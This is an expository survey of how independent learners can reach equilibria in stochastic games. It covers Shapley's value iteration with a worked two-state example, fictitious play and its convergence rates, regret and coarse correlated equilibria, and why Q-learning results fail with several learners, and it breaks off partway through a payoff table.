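# Learning equilibria in stochastic games: three lines of research

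## What is a stochastic game, and what counts as learning its equilibrium?

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. The game moves through a set of states. In each state the players choose actions simultaneously, and their choices together determine each player's immediate payoff and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. In *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, Fink (1964) had in mind several firms competing for a market. Each period's competition depends partly on what the firms did in the period before, and each firm weighs its current profit against the position it will probably hold in the next period. Computer scientists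 often call the model a Markov game and use it to study programs that learn by trial and error alongside other learners. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, give chess, Go, automated warehouses and driving in traffic as examples.

An equilibrium of such a game is a set of behaviours, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. By 1964 mathematicians had proved that equilibria exist in a very wide class of stochastic games. It is harder to determine whether players reach an equilibrium when they learn separately, each adjusting its own behaviour from its own experience, and researchers have answered this only for some kinds of game. The answer also depends on what the players can observe and on what counts as reaching an equilibrium.

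### One-shot games and three kinds of equilibrium

In a one-shot game each player $i$ has finitely many actions, and every joint action $a$ (one action from each player) gives it a payoff $r^i(a)$. Players may randomise, so a policy here is a probability for each action. Write $U^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})$ for the payoff that player $i$ expects when it uses $\pi^i$ and the others use $\pi^{-i}$. The equilibrium that Nash introduced in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* is a profile $\pi_*$ with

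$$U^i(\pi^i_*, \pi^{-i}_*) \ge U^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i}_*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } \pi^i.$$

A strategy profile is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy.

Players at a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. Two looser notions allow their actions to be correlated. Suppose a device draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution and privately recommends to each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying after hearing its recommendation, and a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no player gains by committing to a fixed action before hearing it.

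Two drivers at a crossing show the difference between a correlated equilibrium and a CCE. Each can go, stop with the engine off, or stop with the engine running. Going while the other stops gives a payoff of 1, a crash gives each driver −10, and stopping gives 0 with the engine off and −0.1 with it on. A traffic light that signals one driver, chosen at random, to go and the other to stop with the engine off is a correlated equilibrium, because the driver told to stop knows that the other is going. If the light instead signals the stopping driver to keep the engine running, that driver would do better to switch it off, so this is no longer a correlated equilibrium. It is still a CCE, because a driver who always obeys averages 0.45, while one who commits in advance to going averages −4.5 and one who commits to stopping with the engine off gets 0. So in a CCE the players may spend half their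 time on an action that is worse than another action whatever the opponent does. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE, but learning a CCE is a much weaker result than learning a Nash equilibrium.

### Adding states

A stochastic game has a finite set of states. When the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$, player $i$ receives the reward $r^i(s,a)$ and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. Play continues for infinitely many rounds $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, and each player wants to maximise the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r^i(s_k, a_k)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight.

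*A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, a 2018 paper on zero-sum games, gives two readings of the discount: the players are impatient, or the game has a fixed chance of stopping after every round. Shapley's original game was of the second kind, with a positive probability of ending play for every pair of moves in every state (Kalogiannis 2021, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*). If $s$ is the smallest of these probabilities and $M$ the largest single payoff, neither player can expect to win or lose more than $M/s$ in total.

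A stationary policy depends only on the current state, whereas a general policy can depend on the whole history of play. A stationary Nash equilibrium, or Markov perfect equilibrium, is a profile of stationary policies from which no player gains by deviating alone, whatever the starting state. When the other players' stationary policies are fixed, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, the one-player version of the model that Yang and Wang (2020) describe in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*. A discounted Markov decision process always has a stationary optimal policy, so it is enough to check deviations to other stationary policies, even though players could also use policies that depend on the history.

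Stationary equilibria are usually a small subset of all equilibria. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) illustrates this with a repeated game, which is a stochastic game with a single state. Its stationary equilibrium payoffs are those of the one-shot game. But by the folk theorem, when the discount factor is close enough to 1, history-dependent threats and promises can support any feasible payoff that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Knowing only that learning converges to some equilibrium would therefore tell us little about the outcome, which is one reason most learning results aim at stationary equilibria.

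### The Q-function, the auxiliary game and Shapley's iteration

Suppose player $i$ knows its continuation value $v^i(s')$, the discounted payoff it expects from each possible next state onward. The full worth of a joint action is then

$$Q^i(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} v^i(s')\, p(s' \mid s,a) + r^i(s,a).$$

This table is the player's Q-function. (Many algorithms keep a smaller table, with one entry for each state and each of the player's own actions, which averages over what the others do.) At each state, the players' Q-functions give the payoffs of a one-shot game, called the auxiliary game. At a stationary equilibrium, the players play a Nash equilibrium of every auxiliary game. This condition is circular because the auxiliary payoffs contain continuation values, which depend on how everyone plays.

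Shapley broke the circle for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A one-shot zero-sum game has a single value, written val, which is the most that player 1 can guarantee itself and the least to which player 2 can hold it. Shapley's value iteration starts from any guess $v_0$, solves the auxiliary game at every state, and takes the resulting values as the next guess:

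$$v_{n+1}(s) = \text{val}\Big[\, r(s,\cdot) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\cdot)\, v_n(s') \Big].$$

The iteration converges because each step brings any two guesses closer together. If two guesses differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, the auxiliary payoffs they produce differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Changing every entry of a payoff table by at most $\epsilon$ changes its value by at most $\epsilon$, so after one step the guesses also differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. Repeating the step moves all guesses towards one fixed point, which is the value of the game. A player who uses an optimal policy of the auxiliary game at each state, computed at the fixed point, guarantees that value, and this policy is stationary. This is Shapley's theorem: every discounted two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has a value, and both players have stationary optimal policies.

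A small example makes the effect of states visible. In state 1 each player picks action 1 or 2. Player 1 receives 1 from player 2 if they match and 0 otherwise. Matching on action 1 sends play to state 2; every other outcome leaves it in state 1. In state 2 nobody has a choice, the payoff is 0, and play returns to state 1. The discount factor is 1/2. With $v$ for the value of state 1 and $w$ for that of state 2, player 1's auxiliary payoffs in state 1 are:

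| | Player 2 picks 1 | Player 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 1 | $1 + w/2$ | $v/2$ |
| Player 1 picks 2 | $v/2$ | $1 + v/2$ |

Value iteration from zero gives the following.

| Step | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.679 | 0.250 | 0.571 |
| 3 | 0.779 | 0.339 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.828 | 0.390 | 0.562 |
| Limit | 0.877 | 0.438 | 0.562 |

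The limit is exactly $5 - \sqrt{17} \approx 0.877$, the value of state 1. At the fixed point $w = v/2$, and the formula for the value of a two-by-two game gives $v^2 - 10v + 8 = 0$. The equation's other root is above 9, which is impossible because payoffs of at most 1 add up to at most 2 at this discount.

If state 1 were the whole game, both players would choose each action half the time. In the equilibrium of the full game, both choose action 1 in state 1 with probability 0.562. Player 2 loses less from a match on action 1 than from a match on action 2 (1.219 against 1.438), because a match on action 1 leads to a round in which player 2 loses nothing. If player 1 mixed evenly, player 2 would therefore always choose action 1, so player 1 has to choose action 1 more often to make player 2 indifferent between the two actions. A player 1 who always mixed evenly could guarantee itself only 0.8,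 and a player 2 who did so could lose as much as 1. If both mix evenly, player 1 gets 0.889, which player 1 could raise by 0.111 and player 2 could lower by 0.089. The even mix is therefore an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon \approx 0.111$ when play starts in state 1.

### Many players with arbitrary payoffs

Fink extended the existence result to any finite number of players with unrestricted ("general-sum") payoffs, and let each player have its own discount factor. Takahashi gave a proof at the same time in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*. Fink's argument starts with an arbitrary stationary policy for each player. With the others' policies fixed, each player faces a one-player problem, and a contraction like Shapley's shows that its optimal values are unique. Fink then collects all the policies that are best responses, state by state, in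 the auxiliary games built from those values. This set is convex, and it varies with the starting profile in a way that meets the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so some profile is a best response to itself and is therefore an equilibrium.

The theorem gives no procedure for finding that profile. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that Shapley's iteration has no counterpart here, because a general-sum auxiliary game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and then it has no single value. Computing a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-hard even in one-shot games, so researchers expect it to take more than polynomial time.

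### Fixed horizons and average payoffs

Much of the recent theory uses an episodic game. Play lasts a fixed number of steps $H$, then restarts from the same state, and the players adjust their policies between episodes. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, define their basic model this way. A zero-sum episodic game can be solved backwards from the last step, without circularity, but optimal policies may then depend on the step as well as the state. In the example, the steps of value iteration from zero exactly solve the discounted game cut off after one, two, three and four rounds. With one round left the players mix evenly, and with two left they choose action 1 with probability 0.571.

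The average-payoff game has no discounting. Only the long-run payoff per round matters, so a bad stretch at the start has no effect, and the contraction argument fails because $\gamma$ is 1. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, nonetheless proved that two-player zero-sum games of this kind have a value when they have finitely many states and actions. This value is the limit of the discounted values, measured per round, as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the example the limit is $(3-\sqrt5)/2 \approx 0.382$ per round, compared with 0.5 if play never left state 1.

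### What the players know

Value iteration requires knowing the whole game. A learner usually knows less, and Ozdaglar and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, a player knows its own payoffs and the transition probabilities, and it observes the others' actions. In the second, it knows neither payoffs nor transitions in advance but still observes the others' actions. In the third, called payoff-based or bandit feedback, it observes only the state, its own action and its own payoff, and it may not even know that it has an opponent. In the two-state game, a payoff-based player 1 would notice that action 1 sometimes yields 1 and sometimes 0, but could not tell whether an opponent or chance caused the difference. A player doesn't know the others' payoffs in any of the three cases, so it cannot assume that the game is zero-sum.

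Some theorems use feedback that fits none of these cases. Yorulmaz and colleagues also analyse "full feedback", in which each player learns after every episode the exact value of each of its own actions in each state, given the other players' policies. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning*, consider players on a network who see only what their neighbours do.

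Algorithms differ in how much coordination they require as well as in what information they give each player. An algorithm can show each player only its own payoffs and still require all players to hold their policies fixed during agreed phases or to use the same random numbers. Learning is independent when each player updates from its own observations, with no communication or shared randomness. It is radically uncoupled if the players also do not observe one another's actions. These differences matter when comparing guarantees, because an algorithm described as "decentralised" may still rely heavily on a shared random seed.

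### What it means to converge

Suppose the players play only the matching game of state 1, without the move to state 2, and take turns switching to their best response. From (1,1), player 2 switches to action 2, player 1 follows, player 2 switches back to action 1, and player 1 follows again. Over every four rounds, each player uses each action half the time, as in the equilibrium. But in every round, one of them could have gained 1 by choosing a different action.

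Play of this sort converges only on average. Best-iterate convergence means that at least one policy profile used during learning comes close to equilibrium, though the players may be unable to tell which. Last-iterate convergence means that the policies currently in use approach equilibrium and stay near it. Someone who wants to predict behaviour, or to deploy what the players have learned, would normally want last-iterate convergence.

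Averaging also needs more care in stochastic games than in one-shot games, because a policy affects which states come up. Averaging the policies state by state can produce different play from picking one past round at random and following its policies throughout. The theorems often rely on the second procedure, which requires shared randomness so that all players pick the same round.

Convergence results also differ in what converges. In *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020) prove that the players' beliefs about one another and about their Q-functions converge. The players' actions are best responses to those beliefs and may keep switching for ever. Sayin and colleagues contrast this with an earlier, weaker result for general games, in which only a weighted record of past joint actions approaches a set of generalised equilibria.

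### Three lines of research

Researchers have approached learning in stochastic games from three directions. The oldest extends fictitious play, a 1951 rule for repeated games. Each player counts how often the others have chosen each action, treats those frequencies as a fixed policy, and plays a best response. In a stochastic game, a player can keep a separate count for every state and best-respond in that state's auxiliary game, whose payoffs are the player's current Q-values. These payoffs change as the players learn, so Sayin and colleagues have players update their Q-functions much more slowly than their counts. The beliefs then converge to a stationary equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, provided that play returns to every state infinitely often. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) lists zero-sum games and games in which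 all players share one payoff among the classes where such rules converge. These rules usually require each player to observe the others' actions.

In a second line of research, each player runs a single-agent reinforcement learning method and treats the other players as part of the environment. If the others' policies are fixed, the player faces a Markov decision process, for which reinforcement learning has reliable methods. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experienced payoffs, and policy gradient adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the expected payoff. Payoff feedback can be enough to run these methods. But the other players are also learning, so each player's decision process keeps changing and the single-learner proofs no longer apply. Positive results depend on the game's structure or on careful tuning. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic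 Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) cites convergence of both methods in two-player zero-sum games, and *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) cites a polynomial rate for policy gradient in Markov potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its own policy.

The third line studies a single player and assumes nothing about the others. It measures regret, the payoff the player lost compared with a stated benchmark, for instance the best fixed action in hindsight. In one-shot games, if every player's regret against that benchmark vanishes, their average joint play approaches a CCE. A stricter benchmark, which lets the player replace each action it used with another, gives a correlated equilibrium. This reasoning fails when states change, because a different policy would have taken the player to different states, where it would have met opponents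 whose own policies were changing in ways it never observed. Yorulmaz and colleagues give a radically uncoupled algorithm that, under full feedback, approaches a CCE of any discounted general-sum game in less than exponential time. They also show that, under a standard conjecture about PPAD, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such equilibria to high accuracy as an average over a limited number of independently chosen policies, which is the form independent learning produces. Stationary CCE are also PPAD-hard to compute.

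## Why do results for repeated games and single agents not carry over?

A stochastic game with one state is a repeated game, and a stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process. Theorists have known since the 1950s how to learn an equilibrium in some repeated games, and since about 1990 how to learn an optimal policy in a Markov decision process. The proofs for repeated games depend on fixed payoffs, and those for decision processes depend on a fixed environment, but both change in a stochastic game with several learners.

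### Fictitious play with a single state

G. W. Brown, at the RAND Corporation, proposed fictitious play as an iterative way to solve zero-sum games. A player's belief $\hat\pi_k$ about the other is the frequency of the other's past actions, and after seeing the action $a_k$ in round $k$ the player updates it:

$$\hat\pi_{k+1} = \hat\pi_k + \tfrac{1}{k+1}\,(a_k - \hat\pi_k).$$

A player needs to know its own payoffs, but not the other player's, to play a best response to this belief. Robinson proved in 1951 that the beliefs converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Monderer and Shapley (1996) proved the same for games in which any number of players share one payoff, in *Fictitious play property for games with identical interests*. Their theorem also covers games with the same best responses as a shared-payoff game.

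Ozdaglar and colleagues present a proof of the zero-sum case that Harris published in 1998. Let $A$ hold player 1's payoffs, and let $p$ and $q$ be the frequencies with which players 1 and 2 have used their actions. The duality gap

$$V(p,q) = \max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^\top A)_j$$

is the total that the two players could gain by deviating, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Late in the process each round barely changes the frequencies, so play resembles a smooth flow in which $p$ moves towards $b$, a best response to $q$, and $q$ moves towards $c$, a best response to $p$. The flow is $\dot p = b - p$, $\dot q = c - q$, and while $b$ and $c$ remain best responses,

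$$\dot V = b^\top A(c-q) - (b-p)^\top A c = -(b^\top A q - p^\top A c) = -V.$$

The two $b^\top A c$ terms cancel. When a player switches action, the old and new actions have the same payoff, so $V$ stays continuous and shrinks exponentially. Time in the flow is the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the gap after $t$ rounds is proportional to $1/t$. Results on approximating such flows show that fictitious play in discrete rounds has the same limit, but not that it converges at the same speed.

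Outside these classes, fictitious play can fail to converge, as Shapley showed in 1964 with a game of two players and three actions. Player 1 earns 1 for matching player 2. Player 2 earns 1 for answering action 1 with 3, action 3 with 2, or action 2 with 1. All other payoffs are 0, and the only equilibrium gives each action probability 1/3. Play that starts at (1,1) moves through (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2) and (2,1), then returns to (1,1). The players repeat each pair for a run of rounds, because a player switches only once the new action's total payoff against the opponent's past play has caught up with the old one's. It follows that each run is as long as the previous run plus the run three before it, up to rounding. Runs therefore grow by a factor of about 1.47, and each full cycle takes about ten times as long as the last. The observed frequency of each action keeps swinging between about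 13% and 59% and never converges to 1/3.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that a cycle is stable under the continuous-time version of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time limit of the multiplicative-weights algorithm. Shapley's cycle is therefore not specific to one learning rule. It also stays stable under small changes to the payoffs. The starting point can still matter. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, found that fictitious play reached equilibrium from about a third of random starts in one game of this family. The cycle isn't obviously bad for the players, who together earn 1 in every round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium.

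### How fast fictitious play converges

Robinson's argument implies that on an $m \times n$ zero-sum game the gap falls at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. On a 10-by-10 game this rate is $t^{-1/18}$, so halving the bound takes $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$, at which halving the gap takes only four times as many rounds.

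Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted the conjecture for players who may break ties in any way. In their game both players have $n$ actions, and player 1 earns 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. They construct a slow run for two actions, embed parts of it in a run for three actions, and repeat this up to $n$ actions, where the rate is $t^{-1/n}$. The construction repeatedly chooses among tied best responses, so the ties seemed a likely cause of the slow rate. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) supported this explanation by showing that Karlin's rate holds for a class of games that includes this one if players break ties by a fixed rule.

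Fictitious play can converge slowly even when ties play no part. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a 10-by-10 game in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap falls only as $t^{-1/3}$. Nine of the actions form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play spends a long phase in one copy before moving to the next, and the links between copies cancel the progress made, as though fictitious play had restarted. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, built a game for every whole number $k \ge 2$ with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player, in which the gap falls as $t^{-1/k}$, also with no ties after the first round. They checked the proof in Lean. Their game with 76 actions per player has rate $t^{-1/8}$, so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. Therefore,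 no single power of $t$ bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. Abernethy and colleagues leave open which games do obey Karlin's rate.

Fictitious play can converge slowly even when all players receive the same payoff. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) constructs two-player games of this kind in which fictitious play needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions, however the players break ties. Such games may be rare. *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2017) shows that continuous-time fictitious play converges exponentially fast in almost every potential game, the one-shot counterpart of a Markov potential game. The slow examples also limit any worst-case speed guarantee for fictitious play in stochastic games.

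### Low regret leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium

Regret asks less of a player than reaching an equilibrium. Player $i$'s external regret after $T$ rounds compares what it earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same play by the others:

$$R^i_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^T r^i(a, a^{-i}_t) - \sum_{t=1}^T r^i(a_t).$$

Let $\mu$ be the distribution that picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and repeats its joint action. Dividing by $T$ turns both sums into averages under $\mu$:

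$$\frac{R^i_T}{T} = \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[r^i(a, a^{-i})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[r^i(a^i, a^{-i})\big].$$

The right-hand side is what player $i$ would gain by committing to one action instead of following $\mu$. If it is at most $\varepsilon$ for every player, $\mu$ is an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE. In a zero-sum game, the realised payoffs cancel when the two players' regrets are added, so the duality gap of the average policies equals $(R^1_T + R^2_T)/T$. The average policies approach a Nash equilibrium as this gap goes to zero.

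Fictitious play does not keep regret low against every opponent. With two players, it is the same as follow the leader, which always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. An opponent can predict that action. In a matching game with two actions, an opponent who always mismatches holds the player's payoff to 0, although one fixed action would have matched in at least half the rounds. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) shows more generally that every deterministic rule can suffer a regret of at least 1/2 per round.

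The remedy is to randomise and to change probabilities gradually. Smoothed fictitious play maximises the expected payoff against the observed frequencies plus a bonus $\varepsilon h(\pi)$, where $h$ rewards spreading probability over several actions. The rule known as follow the regularised leader picks

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{ \sum_{\tau \le t} r^i(\pi, a^{-i}_\tau) + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\, h(\pi) \Big\}.$$

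Dividing the bracket by $t$ gives the smoothed fictitious play objective with $\varepsilon = 1/(\eta t)$, so the two rules are the same, as Baudin and Laraki (2022) point out in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*. With more than two players, the rules match only if each player responds to the joint record of the others' actions, not to separate frequencies for each. If $h$ is entropy, each action's probability is proportional to $e^{\eta \cdot \text{its total payoff}}$. For a close variant with payoffs between 0 and 1, $m$ actions and a well-chosen $\eta$, Hartline bounds the expected regret per round over $T$ rounds by $2\sqrt{\ln m / T}$, which is about 0.02 with three actions and 10,000 rounds.

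If $\varepsilon$ stays constant instead, regret falls only to roughly the size of $\varepsilon$. In zero-sum and shared-payoff games, the frequencies then approach an equilibrium of the game with the bonus included, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

### Two limits on reaching a Nash equilibrium

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no rule in a wide class reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. These rules are uncoupled, meaning that a player's adjustment depends on everyone's current policies and on its own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs: $\dot x^i = F^i(x; u^i)$. The proof assumes only that $F$ is smooth and that play near the equilibrium settles at an exponential rate, so it also covers rules under which players don't respond sensibly.

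A finite example has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to mismatch player 2, player 2 to mismatch player 3, and player 3 to mismatch player 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to mix evenly. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1 must mix a little differently to keep player 3 indifferent, and the only equilibrium moves to $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for some $y$ near 1/2. A rule that converges in the changed game must keep player 1's mix fixed at this new equilibrium. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule also keeps player 1's mix fixed at $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in the original game, for every $y$ near 1/2.

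So near the even mix, player 1's speed does not depend on its own probability, and the same argument covers the other two players. The matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. Exponential convergence requires all its eigenvalues to have negative real parts, but they sum to the total of the diagonal, which is zero, so the rule cannot converge exponentially.

The impossibility result does not apply to zero-sum and shared-payoff games, because a player who knows its own payoffs in these games also knows the others', even if its learning rule doesn't use that knowledge. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that there must be coordination either in the equilibrium concept, as with correlated equilibrium, or in the dynamic. Their *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that when a pure equilibrium exists, random experimentation and recall of the last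 two rounds are enough to reach one with probability 1.

The other limit is computational and applies even to someone who knows every payoff. Computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD contains problems whose solutions must exist because a certain path through an enormous graph has to have a second end, and nobody knows how to find that end quickly in general. "Complete" means that a fast method for Nash equilibrium would give a fast method for every problem in the class. If a simple learning rule reached equilibrium quickly in all games, simulating it would be such a method. A CCE is easier to compute when the number of players is fixed, because a linear program finds one.

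Both limits pass straight to stochastic games, which include one-shot games as a special case. The positive results do not pass so easily.

### One player: Q-learning

A single player in a Markov decision process can learn an optimal policy without knowing the payoffs or the transition probabilities. In Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, the player keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and each of its actions. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it updates

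$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big].$$

The estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 if the player tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step size $\alpha$ shrinks so that the steps have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum. The player can behave in any way that meets these conditions while it learns.

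The proof uses the same contraction as Shapley's value iteration. On average, the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ equals one step of that iteration with a maximum in place of the value of a game. The shrinking step size averages out the noise. This works because the fixed point is the same for every update.

### The auxiliary games change during learning

The theorems of Robinson and of Monderer and Shapley concern repeated play of one fixed game. In a stochastic game, players can run fictitious play separately in each state's auxiliary game, as Baudin and Laraki do in a smoothed form, but the payoffs change as the players learn their continuation values. In the two-state example of the previous section, a match on action 2 is worth 1 to a player who ignores the future and 1.438 to one who knows the continuation values.

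Harris's calculation shows what goes wrong. If the matrix $A$ changes over time, the derivative of the gap becomes

$$\dot V = -V + b^\top \dot A\, q - p^\top \dot A\, c.$$

If no entry of $A$ changes faster than $\delta$, the extra terms total at most $2\delta$, so the gap still shrinks to about $2\delta$. This is one reason Sayin and colleagues update the Q-functions slowly.

Zero-sum games have a further complication, because the auxiliary games the players believe they are playing are not zero-sum until the players reach equilibrium. Each player values a state at what its best response would earn against its current belief, and the two valuations add up to the duality gap, which is zero only at equilibrium. If player 2's payoffs are $B$ rather than $-A$, the cancellation in Harris's proof leaves a term $b^\top (A+B)\, c$, and a proof for stochastic games has to show that this term also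 converges to zero.

The difficulty disappears when the players' actions do not affect the transitions. Continuation values then add the same amount to every entry of a state's payoff table, so, as Baudin and Laraki note, the players can ignore them and learn each state's game separately.

### Each player's environment moves

In the decision process that one player faces, the payoffs and transition probabilities are averages over what the others do. Q-learning finds a best response while those averages stay fixed, but they shift when the others learn as well. In the two-state example, the probability that player 1's action 1 leads to state 2 is simply the probability that player 2 also picks action 1. The correct Q-values for player 1 in state 1 depend heavily on player 2's policy:

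| Player 2's policy in state 1 | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.562 (equilibrium) | 0.877 | 0.877 |
| Evenly mixed | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| Always action 2 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

Suppose player 2 mixes evenly for a long time. Player 1 learns that action 2 is better and settles on it. Player 2's best response is then action 1, which lowers the value of player 1's chosen action from 1 to 0.667. Player 1 corrects its estimates slowly because its step size has been shrinking. Once it does, player 2 has reason to switch again. Two Q-learners can keep reacting to each other in this way, and Baudin and Laraki note that the convergence of Q-learning does not extend to several players.

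In a game with one state, low-regret methods handle an opponent whose strategy changes, because the player can work out what each action would have earned against the actions the opponent took. In a game with several states, the player cannot work this out, because other actions could have led to states it did not visit, and it never sees how the opponent would have played there.

### Payoffs are not concave in a player's own policy

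In a one-shot game, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities. An even mixture of two policies earns the average of what they earn, so small steps uphill lead to a best response. In a stochastic game this fails even with a single player. Suppose that in state 1 the player can stop, which pays 1 and ends play, or continue to state 2 for no immediate payoff. In state 2 it can claim 3 or pass for 0, and play ends either way. The discount factor is 1/2. If it continues with probability $x$ and claims with probability $y$, its payoff is

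$$J(x,y) = (1-x) + 1.5\,xy.$$

Always stopping and always passing ($x=y=0$) earns 1, while always continuing and always claiming ($x=y=1$) earns 1.5. The policy halfway between them earns 0.875, less than either, because it often continues and then fails to claim. A player that starts at $x=y=0.1$ and follows the gradient lowers $x$, since continuing earns less than stopping while $y$ is small. Once $x$ reaches 0, the player no longer visits state 2, so $y$ stops changing and the payoff stays at 1.

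The inequality that ties low regret to a CCE would still hold if players chose whole stationary policies instead of actions. But follow the regularised leader would lose its guarantees, because they assume payoffs that are linear or at least concave in the player's choice, and payoffs in a stochastic game are generally not concave in a player's stationary policy. Baudin and Laraki point out that no gradient method has a general guarantee of reaching even a local Nash equilibrium in stationary policies.

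A player could restore linearity by treating each deterministic stationary policy as one action in a one-shot game and drawing one at random before play starts. But 20 states with 5 actions each give about 95 trillion such policies. A single draw is also a poor substitute for randomising on each visit, because an opponent who has seen the player's action in a state knows what it will do there on every later visit.

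Working state by state avoids this, because the payoff of an auxiliary game is linear in the player's probabilities at that state. In the stopping example, claiming is the better action in state 2 whatever the player does in state 1. Once the player values state 2 at 3, continuing is worth 1.5, which is more than stopping. Baudin and Laraki's players therefore track the frequencies of past actions in each state and an estimate of its continuation value, and the auxiliary games change as that estimate changes.

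## How does fictitious play extend to games with changing states?

With one state, a player using fictitious play needs only a record of the other player's past actions and its own payoffs. With several states, it must also decide what its best response should maximise. It can look for the policy that does best in the whole game against the other player's past behaviour, or it can estimate the continuation values and pick the best action in the current state's auxiliary game. Most of the convergence theorems cover the second approach, and they differ mainly in how the players form and update that estimate.

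### Early attempts

Vrieze and Tijs used fictitious play in 1982 to compute equilibria of discounted zero-sum games without solving a linear program for every state at every step, as Shapley's value iteration does. As Sayin and colleagues describe the method, both players best-respond in auxiliary games built from a common set of continuation values, which are then updated using one player's payoff estimate. This amounts to running fictitious play on a convergent sequence of zero-sum games. Baudin and Laraki count the method as a way to compute the value and not as a way to play, because it updates every state at every step, while people playing a stochastic game are in one state at a time.

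Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman (2007), in *Fictitious play in stochastic games*, tried the whole-game route. At each step, each player averages the other's past stationary policies state by state, finds a stationary policy that earns the most against that average, and adds it to the record. This is also a computation, since nobody actually moves through the states. Their example has two states, two actions per player in each state, and average payoffs without discounting. Player 1 alone controls the transitions: its action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.9, and its action 2 leads to state 2 with probability 0.9, whatever the current state. The payoffs to players 1 and 2 are:

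| | State 1, player 2 picks 1 | State 1, player 2 picks 2 | State 2, player 2 picks 1 | State 2, player 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 picks 2 | 0, 0 | 7, 1 | 2, 0 | 4, 1 |

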